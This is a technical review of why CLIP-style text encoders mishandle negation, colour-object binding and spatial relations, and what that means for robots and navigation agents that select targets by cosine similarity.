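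**Negation inside a relative clause.** Phrases like "not riding an elephant" are short for "who is not riding an elephant", so they are the closest thing to a test of relative clauses. Nobody seems to have scored the full form separately. Sammani and colleagues show one example, "a dog that is not on the grass", for which CLIP returned pictures of dogs on the grass. An instruction containing "the block that is not left of the bowl" would combine negation with a spatial relation, which these encoders also handle poorly.

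*HANCLIP* (2026) includes wordings that negate a whole sentence, such as "It is not true that the opposite of {caption} holds". These wordings cover more of English grammar, but people are unlikely to speak to a robot this way.

NegBench's example templates don't use "except", Park and colleagues didn't search for it when they counted negations in captions, and Kim and colleagues leave it out of the list of negation words they give their parser. The results for "without" make it likely that encoders fail on "except", but they don't test it. "Everything except the knife" also differs from "a table without a knife" because it refers to a set of objects that may have no shared appearance for an encoder to match.

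### Why training teaches so little about "not"

Park and colleagues blame the training captions. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 414 million captioned images used to train open versions of CLIP, for "no", "not" and "without". About 2.9 million captions, or 0.70%, contained one of these words. The share was 0.75% in DataComp-1B and 0.93% in LAION-2B, two larger collections. OpenAI's own training data isn't public, so the explanation depends on it being similar.

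The count misses words such as "never" and "except", which would raise the total a little. More importantly, many of the captions it includes are useless for learning how "not" relates to what a picture shows. Park and colleagues cite a picture of ribs captioned "You will NOT fail with this technique" and a caption about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". Neither word refers to anything missing from the picture. Park and colleagues don't say how common such captions are.

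People rarely caption a photograph with what is missing from it, and a training batch almost never contains both a caption and its negation. The training loss therefore penalizes an encoder as little for ignoring "not" as for ignoring word order. These factors matter more than the rarity of negation, which is a weak explanation on its own because almost three million captions is still a lot of examples.

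Some experimental evidence supports the data explanation. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on 10 million ordinary image-caption pairs, its multiple-choice score on COCO fell from 39.2% to 34.7%. When they added negated captions for the same images, the score rose to 47.3%, which is still low.

*Bi-MCQ* (2026) suggests that the fault lies in how these models compare images with text, and not only in scarce data. Kim and colleagues try to prove something similar. They describe an image as a list of amounts $\alpha_c$, one for each concept c, and a text as a list of weights $\beta_c$. The similarity of image i and query q is then

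$$s(q,i)=\sum_c \alpha_c(i)\,\beta_c(q)$$

An amount is zero if the concept is absent and positive if it is present, because a picture can't contain less than no dog. Take the query "a cat without a dog" and two pictures that differ only in whether a dog is present. The difference between their scores is

$$s(q,i_{\text{cat}})-s(q,i_{\text{cat+dog}})=-\alpha_{\text{dog}}(i_{\text{cat+dog}})\,\beta_{\text{dog}}(q)$$

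The picture without the dog scores higher only if the query's weight for "dog" is negative. If the weight is zero, the two pictures tie. But in training, every picture that matches "a cat without a dog" has a dog amount of zero, so the weight for "dog" has no effect on the similarity of matching pairs. Raising that similarity therefore never pushes the weight below zero.

This explains why an encoder learns so little from correct negated captions alone, but it doesn't show that a single vector can't express exclusion. CLIP's loss also pushes each caption away from the other pictures in the batch. If one of those pictures showed a cat with a dog, the loss would push the weight for "dog" down. Kim and colleagues argue that the encoder would learn only a general effect of "without" from such training, the same for every excluded object. But their argument treats a sentence's vector as the sum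 of its word vectors, which assumes the bag-of-words behaviour it is meant to explain.

The subtraction test by J and colleagues is direct evidence against a strict limit. They subtracted the vector for B from the vector for A. The result is still a single vector, but it can give B a negative weight, and it ranked pictures better than CLIP's own vector for the sentence.

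## Is the information missing from the text vector, or only lost in the comparison with images?

CLIP's text vector records which colour belongs to which object, at least in short captions, but cosine similarity makes almost no use of this information. The vector also records that a caption contains a negation, but it is much less certain that it records what the negation applies to.

The difference matters because a later component can learn to use what cosine similarity ignores, but can't restore what the vector lacks.

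### An encoder that only adds

As an illustration, suppose a text encoder simpler than CLIP's gives each word its own vector and adds up the vectors in a sentence. The vectors for "block", "blue", "red" and "not" are k, b, r and n, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The matching image encoder adds up the vectors for the contents of a picture, so a blue block has the vector k + b and a red block has k + r.

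The text "block, not blue" becomes k + b + n. Its similarities to the two blocks are

$$\cos(k+b+n,\;k+b)=\frac{2}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt2}\approx 0.82,\qquad \cos(k+b+n,\;k+r)=\frac{1}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt2}\approx 0.41$$

The excluded block scores higher because the text mentions blue. The text vector k − b would rank the blocks correctly, scoring 0 against the blue block and 0.5 against the red one. The space therefore contains a suitable vector, but this encoder never produces it.

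The simplest correction would be a linear map, a matrix A that multiplies every text vector before the comparison. For a pure sum, no such matrix works. A text t ranks the red block above the blue one when (r − b)·At is positive. Getting both "block, blue" and "block, not blue" right requires

$$(r-b)\cdot A(k+b)<0\quad\text{and}\quad(r-b)\cdot A(k+b+n)>0,\quad\text{so}\quad(r-b)\cdot An>0$$

Getting "block, red" and "block, not red" right requires the opposite:

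$$(r-b)\cdot A(k+r)>0\quad\text{and}\quad(r-b)\cdot A(k+r+n)<0,\quad\text{so}\quad(r-b)\cdot An<0$$

Adding "not" shifts the vector by An whichever word it negates, so a shift that fixes one instruction breaks the other.

A nonlinear component could still handle these four instructions by checking whether n and b are both present. But it could not distinguish "red block, not blue" from "blue block, not red", because both are encoded as k + r + b + n. Nor could it distinguish "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere". In these cases the information is missing from the text vector, so no later component can recover it.

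### Which colour belongs to which object?

If CLIP's vectors were pure sums, those swapped captions would have identical vectors. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* using linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen vectors to find out what information the vectors hold. They rendered scenes of two simple shapes in the style of CLEVR, a synthetic dataset, and captioned them in the form "red cube and blue sphere". For each shape, a probe used CLIP's vector to predict which of eight colours that shape had. The test scenes used combinations absent from training. For instance, "brown cube and blue sphere" might appear in training, and "brown cube and red cylinder" only in the test.

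The probes predicted the right colour 100% of the time from text vectors and 96% of the time from image vectors. They scored at least 99% on text and 95% on images on two further datasets of pairs of coloured animals. Accuracy on text stayed above 80% for captions with up to ten shapes.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the results on shapes with 12%, the score from guessing among eight colours. A stricter baseline is an encoder that records both colours but not which shape has which. Guessing between the two colours would score about 56%, slightly more than half, because the colours are the same in an eighth of the scenes and either guess is then right. CLIP's text vectors clearly beat that too. The paper's control experiment is less convincing. It used an encoder trained only to report which colours occur, yet probes on its text vectors still reached 85%. A true bag of words could not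 have scored that high, so some information about word order must have survived in the control.

Cosine similarity makes almost no use of this information. CLIP picked the true caption over the one with swapped colours 58% of the time on the shapes and 50–53% of the time on the animals. Guessing would give 50% on both.

The two encoders seem to store the same fact along different directions. The weights of the text probes and the image probes had a cosine similarity of 0.20 on the shapes, and 0.18 and 0.09 on the animals. If the direction for "the cube is red" in text is poorly aligned with the one in images, that fact adds little to the similarity score.

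Koishigarina and colleagues then tried the linear map that fails for a pure sum. Their method, LABCLIP, leaves CLIP unchanged and scores image vector **i** against text vector **t** as

$$s=\mathbf{i}\cdot A\,\mathbf{t}$$

The matrix A starts as the identity, which changes nothing. Training then adjusts it with CLIP's contrastive loss, using the true captions and copies with the colours swapped. The table shows how often each model gave the true caption the higher score on new scenes.

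| Scenes | CLIP | LABCLIP | CLIP fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Animals, colours tied to position | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| Animals, colours free to vary | 50% | 94% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the text vectors contained the information before training. A matrix gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so it can't separate two captions unless CLIP already gave them different vectors. After training, the similarity between the text and image probes on the shapes rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

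LABCLIP also reached 95% on the shapes without the swapped copies. There are only 192 possible pairs of coloured shapes, so an ordinary batch probably contains many captions that differ only in which shape has which colour. Web captions rarely differ in only this way, and the swapped copies made a large difference on photographs.

However, the map did badly on colour-shape pairs it had not been trained on. On a related dataset that leaves certain pairs out of training, such as every brown cube, LABCLIP scored 1.3%, compared with 94% when every pair had appeared somewhere in training. Fully retraining CLIP did no better on the missing pairs (0.25%). The map may therefore be learning particular pairs, such as "brown cube", more than a general rule for matching colours to objects. That would be a problem for robots, which will meet many pairs that were not in their training data.

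The results on photographs are also harder to interpret. LABCLIP raised CLIP's score on ARO's order test with COCO captions from 48% to 81%, but a grammar checker tested by Hsieh and colleagues reached 74% on the same test without using the images. Part of LABCLIP's gain could therefore come from learning to recognize shuffled captions from their wording alone. The synthetic scenes don't have this problem, because a blue cube is as plausible as a red one.

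Koishigarina and colleagues explicitly leave negation and spatial relations out of their study, so the "not" in their title applies only to attributes. They did run a small spatial test in an appendix, using What'sUp, a benchmark of captions about where things are. CLIP and a map trained on attributes both scored 31%, where guessing gives 25%. A map trained on half of What'sUp and tested on the other half scored 54%. A map can therefore recover some information about position, though much less than about colour. The test can't show whether the rest is missing from the text vector or the image vector.

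### How "no" reaches the final vector

*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) examines the inside of the text encoder using pairs of captions from VALSE, reworded so that both have the same number of tokens, as in "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes".

Their method, causal tracing, works by transplanting pieces of one run into another. They ran CLIP on both sentences and stored the vector of every token at every layer. Then they ran the "some" sentence again, but replaced a single stored vector with its counterpart from the "no" sentence. If the image score moves towards the score of the "no" sentence, that token at that layer must carry some of the negation. The effect is

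$$\text{effect}=\frac{s_{\text{some}}-s_{\text{patched}}}{s_{\text{some}}-s_{\text{no}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the transplant changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the whole difference between the sentences.

In the embeddings and the first three layers, nearly all of the effect came from the position holding the word "no". At layer 4, the effect at that position fell sharply and appeared at the last two positions, the full stop and the end marker. In the middle layers it was spread out, and no single position restored more than 60%. From layer 8 onwards it was concentrated at the end marker.

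The effect has to end up at the end marker, because the score depends on nothing else, so the route it takes is more informative. Transformers move information between positions with components called attention heads, and Quantmeyer and colleagues measured how much more each head attended to "no" than to "some". Only 8% of the heads showed a clear preference. The head with the strongest preference was in layer 4, and it linked the full stop to the word "no" at the point where the tracing shows the effect moving.

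These heads behaved the same way whether CLIP's answer was right or wrong, so the encoder apparently picks up the "no" in both cases and the error arises elsewhere. Some of the error may come from the images, since CLIP answered 69% of the questions correctly overall but 85% when the relevant object filled at least a tenth of the picture.

The tracing results come from only the 153 of 490 pairs that CLIP got clearly right. Each sentence also makes a single statement about what is there, so the experiment can't show whether the encoder attaches "no" to the correct object when a sentence mentions two.

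The negation direction that Sammani and colleagues found has the same gap. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions in varied wordings, then trained a linear classifier on the end marker's vector at each layer to tell the negated captions from the originals. At layer 4, it was at least 99% accurate for all three CLIP models they tried. But the additive encoder would pass this test too, because its sum either includes the vector for "not" or doesn't. The result therefore shows that CLIP registers a negation, but not that it registers what the caption excludes.

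The classifier's weights define a direction, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ when scaled to length 1, and Sammani and colleagues pushed the end marker's vector **h** along it at every layer:

$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

The number α sets the strength of the push, and 0.13 worked best. Larger values removed too much of the sentence's content from the vector.

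Steering raised the share of acceptable top results on the 900 simple queries from 44.9% to 54.3%. The CLIP model trained on millions of negated captions did about as well, scoring slightly lower with the largest of the three judge models and slightly higher with the other two. Another test used ten odd queries, such as "a book not made of paper", each with ten generated pictures that fit the query and ten that didn't. The top picture was right for eight queries with steering and six without.

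If the text vector were a pure sum, steering should not help with exclusions in general, because it pushes every query the same way. In CLIP, however, the push happens inside the network. Changing a vector at layer 4 alters what the end marker picks up from the other words in layer 5 and above, so the final effect can depend on the sentence. This would explain the gain, but nobody has shown that it does. Sammani and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of queries for choosing α, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

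### Can the caption be rebuilt from the vector?

A more demanding test is to recover the whole sentence. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model, T5-large, on about three million web captions to write out each caption from its sentence vector alone. They then tested it on 18,100 short prompts, counting only exact matches as correct. Many of the prompts were deliberately strange, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that the language model could not guess them.

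With numbers and negation excluded, 13.2% of the prompts could be rebuilt from the small CLIP model's text vectors and 28.5% from the large model's. A single vector can in principle hold enough information, since 92.9% could be rebuilt when Kamath and colleagues trained an encoder specifically for this purpose. However, that encoder's vectors were also longer, with 1,024 dimensions against 512 for the small CLIP model and 768 for the large one.

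The table gives results for several kinds of prompt. RoBERTa-CLIP is a version of CLIP whose text encoder was trained on ordinary text before image captions. SBERT is a sentence encoder trained on text alone.

| Example of the prompt type | CLIP, small | CLIP, large | RoBERTa-CLIP | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0% | 33.0% | 1.3% | 54.0% |
| an orange cat | 38.2% | 81.8% | 17.0% | 91.8% |
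| a cat and a dog | 13.4% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 56.0% |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6% | 37.2% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2% | 17.8% | 34.0% | 44.8% |
| a cat that is not yawning | 6.8% | 7.8% | 58.4% | 19.4% |
| a cat that is not on the left | 7.4% | 6.4% | 50.4% | 4.6% |
| a cat that is not to the left of a dog | 0.6% | 0.4% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

In the first row, the small CLIP model scored 3% on prompts like "a cat", although its vector surely encodes which animal the prompt names. The language model tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", and exact matching counts that as a failure. Reconstruction can therefore prove that information is in the vector, but not that it is missing.

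Kamath and colleagues tested prompts in which a description has to go with the right object. Among the captions that T5 rebuilt with all the right words, 52% had them in the wrong order for the small CLIP model and 56% for the large one. Differences between the tasks help to reconcile these errors, which alone would suggest a bag of words, with Koishigarina and colleagues' perfect colour probes. The probes only had to choose among eight colours and had trained on captions of exactly the same form, while T5 had to produce an unusual sentence after training on web captions. T5's language training may also bias it towards the more likely word order. The information can be present in the text vector and still be hard to extract without training examples of the right kind.

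In the negation rows, the same procedure recovered "a cat that is not yawning" 58% of the time from RoBERTa-CLIP and about 7% of the time from the original models. Neither the decoder nor the length of the vector can account for the gap, because the procedure was the same and RoBERTa-CLIP's vectors are no longer than the small CLIP model's. CLIP's vectors probably hold the details of a negation weakly, or in a form that is hard to decode. Sammani and colleagues' 99% is consistent with this, because detecting that a caption contains a negation is far easier than recovering what it says.

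Kamath and colleagues also compared reconstruction with image matching, using 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word. As in Winoground, a model passes a pair only if it chooses the right picture for both captions, so guessing gives 25%. The large CLIP model failed 96% of the time when the rebuilt version of either caption was wrong, and 59% of the time when both were right. They conclude that a caption has to be recoverable for matching to work, but that this isn't enough. The evidence that it has to be recoverable is only a correlation, and some captions may be harder for both tasks.

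T5 rebuilt 92% of prompts like "a cat on the left" or "a cat on the right" from RoBERTa-CLIP's text vectors, but RoBERTa-CLIP's image score on photographs with captions of this kind was 1%. The text vectors therefore recorded left and right, but the comparison with images did not use that information. The image encoder may be part of the cause, since this experiment did not test what its vectors contain.

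There was no negation among the photograph captions, so it remains unknown whether RoBERTa-CLIP's better record of "not" helps it to choose pictures.

### Is a single vector enough in principle?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem is geometric and that training cannot solve it. According to their abstract, no CLIP-like space can do any two of four things at once: represent basic content, bind attributes to objects, represent spatial relations and represent negation. They set out to prove a narrower claim, that representing basic content conflicts with each of the other three.

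They assume that every image and every text is a vector of length 1 and that cosine similarity is the only score. To keep the problem simple, they use concepts that don't overlap, at most as many as the space has dimensions, and give each concept one typical image and one text. They also assume ideal encoders, which would find a suitable arrangement of the vectors if one existed.

The proof about attributes starts from a picture with two objects, x and y. Its vector should be close to both objects and far from all others. Kang and colleagues choose the vector that does this as strongly as possible, and it turns out to be the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1. They then assume that an attribute such as "red" adds a multiple of its own text vector, whatever object it belongs to. For two objects that go equally well with attributes a and b, this gives

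$$\mathbf{i}(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\big)+p\,\mathbf{t}(a)+q\,\mathbf{t}(b)\;\propto\;\mathbf{i}(x_b,y_a)$$

Here δ is a small number, and p and q are the amounts of each attribute. A red car with a black ball gets the same vector as a black car with a red ball.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Representing basic content only requires the picture to be closer to "car" than to something absent from it, and many vectors satisfy that, not just the one that satisfies it most strongly. Kang and colleagues call their assumption about attributes strong, and defend it by adding random noise and finding that the swapped pictures stay almost identical. But random noise is unrelated to which colour belongs to which object, so it can't stand in for a component that records that.

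One extra direction is enough to avoid this conclusion. Let x, y, a, b and m be vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The first picture is x + y + a + b + m, and the swapped picture is x + y + a + b − m. Each of the four words still has a similarity of 0.45 to both pictures, and an absent word still has a similarity of 0. But the two pictures now have a similarity of 0.6 to each other instead of 1, and a caption with the right sign of m will be more similar to the right picture.

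For negation, Kang and colleagues require that "not x" be less similar to "x" than to any other text, that a picture of x match "not x" worse than it matches other texts, and that "not x" and "not y" be more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are. They say that meeting the other requirements forces the vector for "not x" to be exactly the opposite of the vector for "x", which breaks the last one. It doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Give each concept its own direction $\mathbf{e}_x$, for both its picture and its word, and reserve one spare direction **c** for negation:

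$$\mathbf{t}(\text{not }x)=\frac{\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{e}_x}{\sqrt2}$$

Then "not x" has a similarity of −0.71 with both the word and the picture for x, and 0 with those for any other concept. The similarity between "not x" and "not y" is 0.5, compared with 0 between "x" and "y". The space meets all three requirements for single concepts and still represents basic content.

The spatial proof depends on a similar choice, which is to pull each picture's vector towards the captions that fit and push it away from the others with equal force. In the paper's equations, the contradiction disappears if the push is less than half as strong as the pull.

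Kang and colleagues write that retraining CLIP or re-projecting its vectors can't give the vector space the properties it lacks, but LABCLIP is further evidence against this. A linear map raised colour matching to 95% and retraining raised it to 100%, both with one vector for each picture and caption. When Kang and colleagues retrained CLIP on artificial spatial scenes, it stayed at chance on What'sUp. The map that reached 54% on that benchmark had trained on other examples from it. The failure therefore looks like poor transfer from artificial scenes to photographs, which makes retraining harder but not impossible.

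The argument does establish that an additive encoder can't bind attributes, whatever its training data. Negation is also limited, though less severely. In the construction above, "not x" ranks every acceptable picture above the picture of x, but it scores 0 against each acceptable picture, whereas a plain "y" scores 1 against the picture of y. A robot that accepts only pictures scoring above a fixed threshold chosen for ordinary instructions would therefore reject every correct answer to "everything except x".

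### What this predicts for agents

An agent that picks objects or earns reward by cosine similarity will probably have the same defect, because that comparison is the step that failed in these experiments. An agent trained on image goals but given a text vector instead will probably have it too. Its policy was trained on the directions that encode information in image vectors, and CLIP's text vectors encode the colours of objects along different directions.

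A policy that trains on the text vectors themselves need not inherit the loss that occurs in the comparison with images. Like a probe, it can learn to tell "red cube and blue sphere" from the swapped version if its training includes both and they call for different actions. It could learn to respond to "not" in the same way, though CLIP's vectors may contain less information about negation. LABCLIP's 1.3% on unfamiliar pairs suggests that such a policy could follow the combinations it practised and still fail on new ones, such as a brown cube.

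## What happens when a robot picks its target by similarity?

A robot that picks its target by similarity can find many objects from a short name, including kinds that nobody demonstrated to it. It is less reliable when the instruction also mentions a property or a second object, because it may pick something else that matches one of the words. Both tendencies appear in the grasping system F3RM (Feature Fields for Robotic Manipulation), which carried out 31 of 50 written instructions. Shen and colleagues, who built it, attribute 13 of the 19 failures to CLIP features behaving like a bag of words.

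### How F3RM turns a phrase into a grasp

In F3RM, a robot arm picks up a camera on a selfie stick and takes 50 photographs of the table. From these it trains a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene's shape and colours well enough to draw it from new angles. F3RM's version also learns a CLIP feature vector for every point in space. Scanning takes 100 seconds and training takes about 90.

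CLIP normally produces one vector for a whole picture, which the robot couldn't use to locate anything. Shen and colleagues use a modified last layer that gives a separate vector for each patch of the picture, in a 42 by 24 grid. The robot can still compare these patch vectors with text, although CLIP wasn't directly trained on that comparison.

The robot learns how to grasp from ten demonstrations, two for each of five tasks, such as holding a mug by its lip. For each demonstration, it stores the CLIP features at 100 points around the gripper. It then embeds each instruction with CLIP's text encoder and retrieves the two demonstrations whose features are closest to the text embedding. Given "bowl", it retrieves the mug-lip grasp, which also works on bowls.

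The robot then divides the space above the table into cubes 7.5 mm wide. It discards the empty ones and those that resemble another object's name more than the target's. At each remaining cube it tries eight gripper orientations, and adjusts position and angle to lower this cost:

$$\text{cost}(T)=-\,C_{\mathbf q}(T)\cdot\cos(\mathbf z_T,\mathbf Z)$$

Here T is a gripper pose, and $C_{\mathbf q}(T)$ is the similarity between the text vector **q** and the average feature around the gripper. The list $\mathbf z_T$ holds the features at the 100 points, and **Z** is the same list averaged over the demonstrations. The cost function is lowest where the object matches the text and the gripper is positioned on it as in the demonstrations.

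The text vector therefore affects the choice of demonstration, the filtering of cubes and the final pose only through cosine similarity. No component learns to use the vector any other way, so the system cannot recover information that cosine similarity ignores.

### Where the failures came from

Shen and colleagues set up 13 tabletop scenes with distractors (objects the robot should ignore). A trial counted as a success if the robot held the right object stably and put it in a bin.

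| Type of instruction | Successes |
|---|---|
| Colour | 7 of 10 |
| Material | 7 of 10 |
| Relation to another object | 4 of 10 |
| General, such as "mug" | 4 of 10 |
| Kinds of object not demonstrated | 9 of 10 |

Six of the 19 failures were poor grasps, such as gripping a steel jug's handle at a slightly wrong angle. Shen and colleagues attribute the other 13 to CLIP and give two examples. For "mug on a can of spam", the features responded more to the can, and for "black screwdriver", they responded more to other black objects.

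The mug example is what one would expect from an encoder that ignores word order. Suppose again that an encoder only adds up word vectors, and let m, c and s stand for "mug", "can" and "spam". Leaving out "on", the similarities are

$$\cos(m+c+s,\;m)=\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx 0.58,\qquad \cos(m+c+s,\;c+s)=\frac{2}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt2}\approx 0.82$$

The can wins because it matches two of the three words. The speaker mentioned it only to say which mug to take.

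The error on "black screwdriver" more likely has a different cause, on the image side. A pure bag of words would choose correctly, even if "black" counted for much more than "screwdriver", because a black screwdriver matches both words and any other black object matches only one. A screwdriver is thin, for example, so it may fill too little of a patch to give a clear feature. Colour also spreads in the similarity maps, where "blue screwdriver" partly highlights a blue bowl.

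The label "bag of words" seems to cover more than one fault. Instructions about colour, material and relations account for only 12 of the 13 failures, so at least one must have come from a general instruction or one for a new kind of object. If that instruction was as simple as "mug", there was no word order to ignore. Shen and colleagues also found that rewording sometimes improved the retrieval of demonstrations, so the choice of words could explain some failures on simple names.

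Relational instructions did no better or worse than general ones, and with ten trials of each type, a difference of three could be due to chance. F3RM shows that the can-of-spam error happens on a real robot, but it can't show how often it happens. The trials also used the 2021 version of CLIP, although newer encoders have improved little on captions with swapped objects.

### Excluding an object without the word "not"

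F3RM has a way to exclude things, which Shen and colleagues call negative queries. The robot receives the target phrase along with a list of names for other objects, and embeds each name separately. It then compares the feature of each cube with the target and with every name on the list, and finds the name that fits best. If that name fits at least as well as the target, the robot drops the cube. Written out, it keeps a cube v with feature **f**(v) only when

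$$\cos(\mathbf f(v),\mathbf q)>\max_i\,\cos(\mathbf f(v),\mathbf n_i)$$

where **q** is the vector for the target and the $\mathbf n_i$ are the vectors for the listed names. Shen and colleagues describe the rule as a probability with a cutoff of 50%, which comes to the same thing.

This can succeed where a single sentence vector fails. With the adding encoder, "block, not blue" scored 0.82 against the blue block and 0.41 against the red one, which is the wrong way round. Now make "block" the target and "blue block" the negative query:

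| Region | Similarity to "block" | Similarity to "blue block" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue block | 0.71 | 1.00 | Dropped |
| Red block | 0.71 | 0.50 | Kept |

The encoder encodes two ordinary phrases, neither containing the word "not", and a line of code counts a match with one of them against a region. The rule also gives a yes-or-no answer for every region. A robot needs that to follow an instruction like "everything except the blue block", and a ranking alone doesn't provide it.

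Someone still has to choose what goes on the list. F3RM fills it with randomly sampled object names, which help separate the target from its surroundings but aren't based on what the user wants to exclude. If a user typed "not the blue block", the whole phrase would go into the target vector. None of the five types of instruction in the trials was negated, so the results don't show how well the rule carries out an exclusion.

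Listing "can of spam" as a negative query could also have helped with the mug, because under the adding encoder it would remove the can and keep the mug. But a random list of negative queries would include "can of spam" only by luck, and the encoder encodes negative queries no better than targets. If the excluded object were "the block left of the bowl", the robot might also exclude the bowl and the other block.

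### Searching rooms with a similarity map

*CoWs on PASTURE* (Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of similarity map in a much larger experiment. Its agents, called CLIP on Wheels or CoWs, looked for objects in simulated homes without any training in navigation. A CoW moves to the edge of the space it has seen, compares each new camera view with the target text and adds the scores to a map of the floor. When a score passes a threshold, the CoW drives to that spot and stops.

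Their benchmark, PASTURE, has 2,520 tasks, 360 in each of seven settings. Some tasks describe the target's appearance ("small, red apple") and others its surroundings ("house plant on a dresser near a spray bottle"). In the distractor versions, the room contains a second object of the same kind. The table shows success rates for two CoWs. One is the best of those that used CLIP directly, and it compared the text with nine patches of the view. The other is the best overall, and it used OWL-ViT, a CLIP-like model further trained to draw boxes around objects. The first row comes from RoboTHOR, an older benchmark set in the same rooms.

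| Target given as | CLIP on image patches | OWL-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Name only (RoboTHOR) | 20.3% | 26.7% |
| Appearance | 13.3% | 26.4% |
| Surroundings | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Appearance, with distractor | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| Surroundings, with distractor | 10.8% | 16.1% |
| Hidden object, such as "mug under the bed" | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Hidden object, with visible distractor | 17.8% | 14.4% |

Without a distractor, the agent doesn't need the description. If a room has one house plant, the agent can search for "house plant" and ignore the rest of the phrase. Yet both agents did about seven percentage points worse when the phrase described the surroundings, so the extra words probably did harm. That fits the can-of-spam error, since "dresser" and "spray bottle" give the agent two more things to match. The comparison isn't exact, because the two benchmarks use different episodes.

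Gadre and colleagues conclude that CoWs use descriptions of an object's appearance better than descriptions of its surroundings. This holds for the OWL-ViT agent, but the CLIP agent scored the same on both, and the small difference in its scores when distractors were present could be noise.

The scores with distractors are hard to interpret because a second apple makes it easier to pick the wrong one but also gives the agent another chance to come across an apple at all. The main results don't include a search of the same rooms for plain "apple", which would show how much the word "red" contributes. Gadre and colleagues sorted the OWL-ViT agent's failures by cause. Never seeing the target was about as common as seeing it without recognising it, and distractors increased the share of recognition failures.

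The CLIP agent did better with hidden objects than with visible objects described in either way, and a visible distractor made no difference. One explanation is that a bag of words suits this task. If the phrase "mug under the bed" draws the agent to the bed, it goes to the right place, and a second mug elsewhere won't distract it much. Gadre and colleagues suggest instead that the distractors matter less because they are smaller than the furniture, though both explanations could be true.

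A later paper, *Reliable Semantic Understanding for Real World Zero-shot Object Goal Navigation* (2024), reports that its system scores higher than the CoWs on PASTURE, especially for uncommon objects and for hidden objects with distractors. PASTURE has no task with a negated instruction.

### Training on pictures, then giving instructions in words

Some agents never compute a similarity score when they act, but still depend on the match between text and images. One is ZSON, the navigation agent that trains on goal photographs and then receives its goals as text. Majumdar and colleagues trained it on 7.2 million episodes in 800 scanned buildings. Khandelwal and colleagues instead trained an agent on text vectors of object names. That agent needed labelled objects in its training scenes, and it succeeded only about half as often on new kinds of object as on familiar ones.

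The replacement works to a degree for plain names. ZSON reached the named object in 31.3% of episodes in one set of buildings, compared with 11.3% for the best earlier agent that also hadn't been trained to navigate to named objects. Its success rates in two other sets were 25.5% and 15.3%.

The reason to expect trouble with relations and negation lies in how the policy takes in its goal. Its first step multiplies the goal vector by a matrix of weights, W. If two instructions have text vectors $\mathbf t_1$ and $\mathbf t_2$, the rest of the policy can tell them apart only through

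$$W(\mathbf t_1-\mathbf t_2)$$

Training adjusted W using only image vectors, but CLIP's text vectors encode the colours of objects, and perhaps relations too, along largely different directions from image vectors. The policy could respond weakly or arbitrarily to a change along those directions, and there is no reason to expect the response to be correct. The same applies to whatever change "not" makes to the text vector.

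Majumdar and colleagues tried longer instructions in one house, with five runs of each. The agent went to the kitchen for "kitchen sink" and "sink and a stove", and to the bathroom for "bathroom sink" and "sink and a toilet". They take this as a sign that such agents can understand complex instructions, but an unordered list of the words would lead to the same rooms. "A sink with no stove nearby" would be more informative, since an agent that ignored "no" would head for the kitchen. They report no test with a negation or with a relation that depends on word order.

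The Minecraft agent *STEVE-1* encodes text with MineCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. A small network called the prior then converts the text vector into a visual-style one before the policy uses it as a goal. To train the policy, its developers picked later moments in recorded play, used the MineCLIP vector of each as the goal, and had the policy predict the actions that led there.

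The prior's training data makes it unlikely to correct MineCLIP's errors on negation, though in principle it could, much as a trained linear map corrected CLIP's colour matching. The data consists of 2,000 clips labelled by hand and another 50,000 examples, found by taking 10,000 instructions and collecting the five clips that MineCLIP matched most closely to each. If MineCLIP matched "don't chop the tree" with clips of chopping, the prior would learn to make the same mistake.

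In another experiment, the developers retrained the prior without any instructions containing "dirt" or "dig", and the agent could still dig holes and collect dirt on request. They conclude that most of the text understanding comes from MineCLIP rather than the prior. This helps with new nouns and verbs, but the agent probably also inherits MineCLIP's mistakes.

The agent's method of choosing actions would then exaggerate the error. Left alone, the policy often ignored its goal, so the developers compute its action scores f with and without the goal and amplify the difference:

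$$(1+\lambda)\,f(\text{goal})-\lambda\,f(\text{no goal})$$

For text instructions, λ was set to 6, which makes any difference between the scores for two goals seven times as large. This setting greatly improved performance on ordinary instructions. If "don't chop the tree" produced nearly the same goal as "chop the tree", the setting would also make the agent chop more persistently.

None of the 14 evaluation prompts in *STEVE-1* contains a negation or a relation between objects, and most are as short as "chop a tree". The agent collected 9.2 blocks on average with "get dirt" and 26.7 with "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt", which is closer to a list of keywords than a sentence. The longer prompt may have worked better because the effects of related words simply add up, although repetition could also help an encoder that captures grammar.

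The choice of verb also matters. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that STEVE-1 responded to "kill" followed by an animal's name but not to "hunt". STEVE-1 therefore responds to more than nouns, but its sensitivity to particular words is little evidence of whether it uses grammar.

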